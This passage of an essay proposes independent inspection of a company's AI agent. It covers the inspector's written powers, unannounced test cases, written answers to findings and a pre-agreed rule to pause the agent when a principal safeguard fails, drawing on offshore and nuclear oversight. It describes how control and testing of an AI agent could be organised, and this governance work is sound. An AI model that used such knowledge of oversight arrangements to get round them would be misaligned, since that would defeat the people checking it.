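The company doesn't need embedded evaluators. A security engineer from another department could check the tests every three months, as long as the engineer doesn't report to the manager who runs the agent. An outside firm could run the yearly attack. For safeguards that the model's developer controls, such as trained behaviour, the company should ask for reports by the developer's evaluators and read what the evaluators say about the limits of their access.

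The inspector's powers should be in writing before the first inspection. They should include the right to:

- see the live settings, the source code and all test results, including the failures
- test things that are not on the company's list
- plant test cases without warning the staff on call, within agreed safety limits
- speak to engineers without their managers
- report to a senior manager who is not responsible for the agent
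- test a repair before the company closes the finding
- tell the board, and any customer who receives the report, that the company withheld something

The company should have to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date and, if it disagrees, give its reasons, as a nuclear operator does when it rejects its committee's advice. The 2015 regulations also make the offshore operator responsible for ensuring that the verifier gives each task to qualified people, so hiring an inspector doesn't end the company's responsibility.

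It is less clear whether the inspector should be able to stop the agent. Offshore verifiers cannot shut down a platform, which makes sense because inspectors who make operating decisions become partly responsible for the results and may later have to judge their own choices. But offshore operators also answer to a regulator that can intervene, and the imaginary company has no such regulator.

A rule agreed in advance would solve most of this problem. If the inspector reports that a principal safeguard has failed, the company pauses the agent and may restart it only after the inspector has tested the repair. If a supporting safeguard fails, the company might have two weeks to repair it before the same rule applies. The inspector then only has to report what the test found. If the chief executive overrules the pause, the board should receive the inspector's report the same day.
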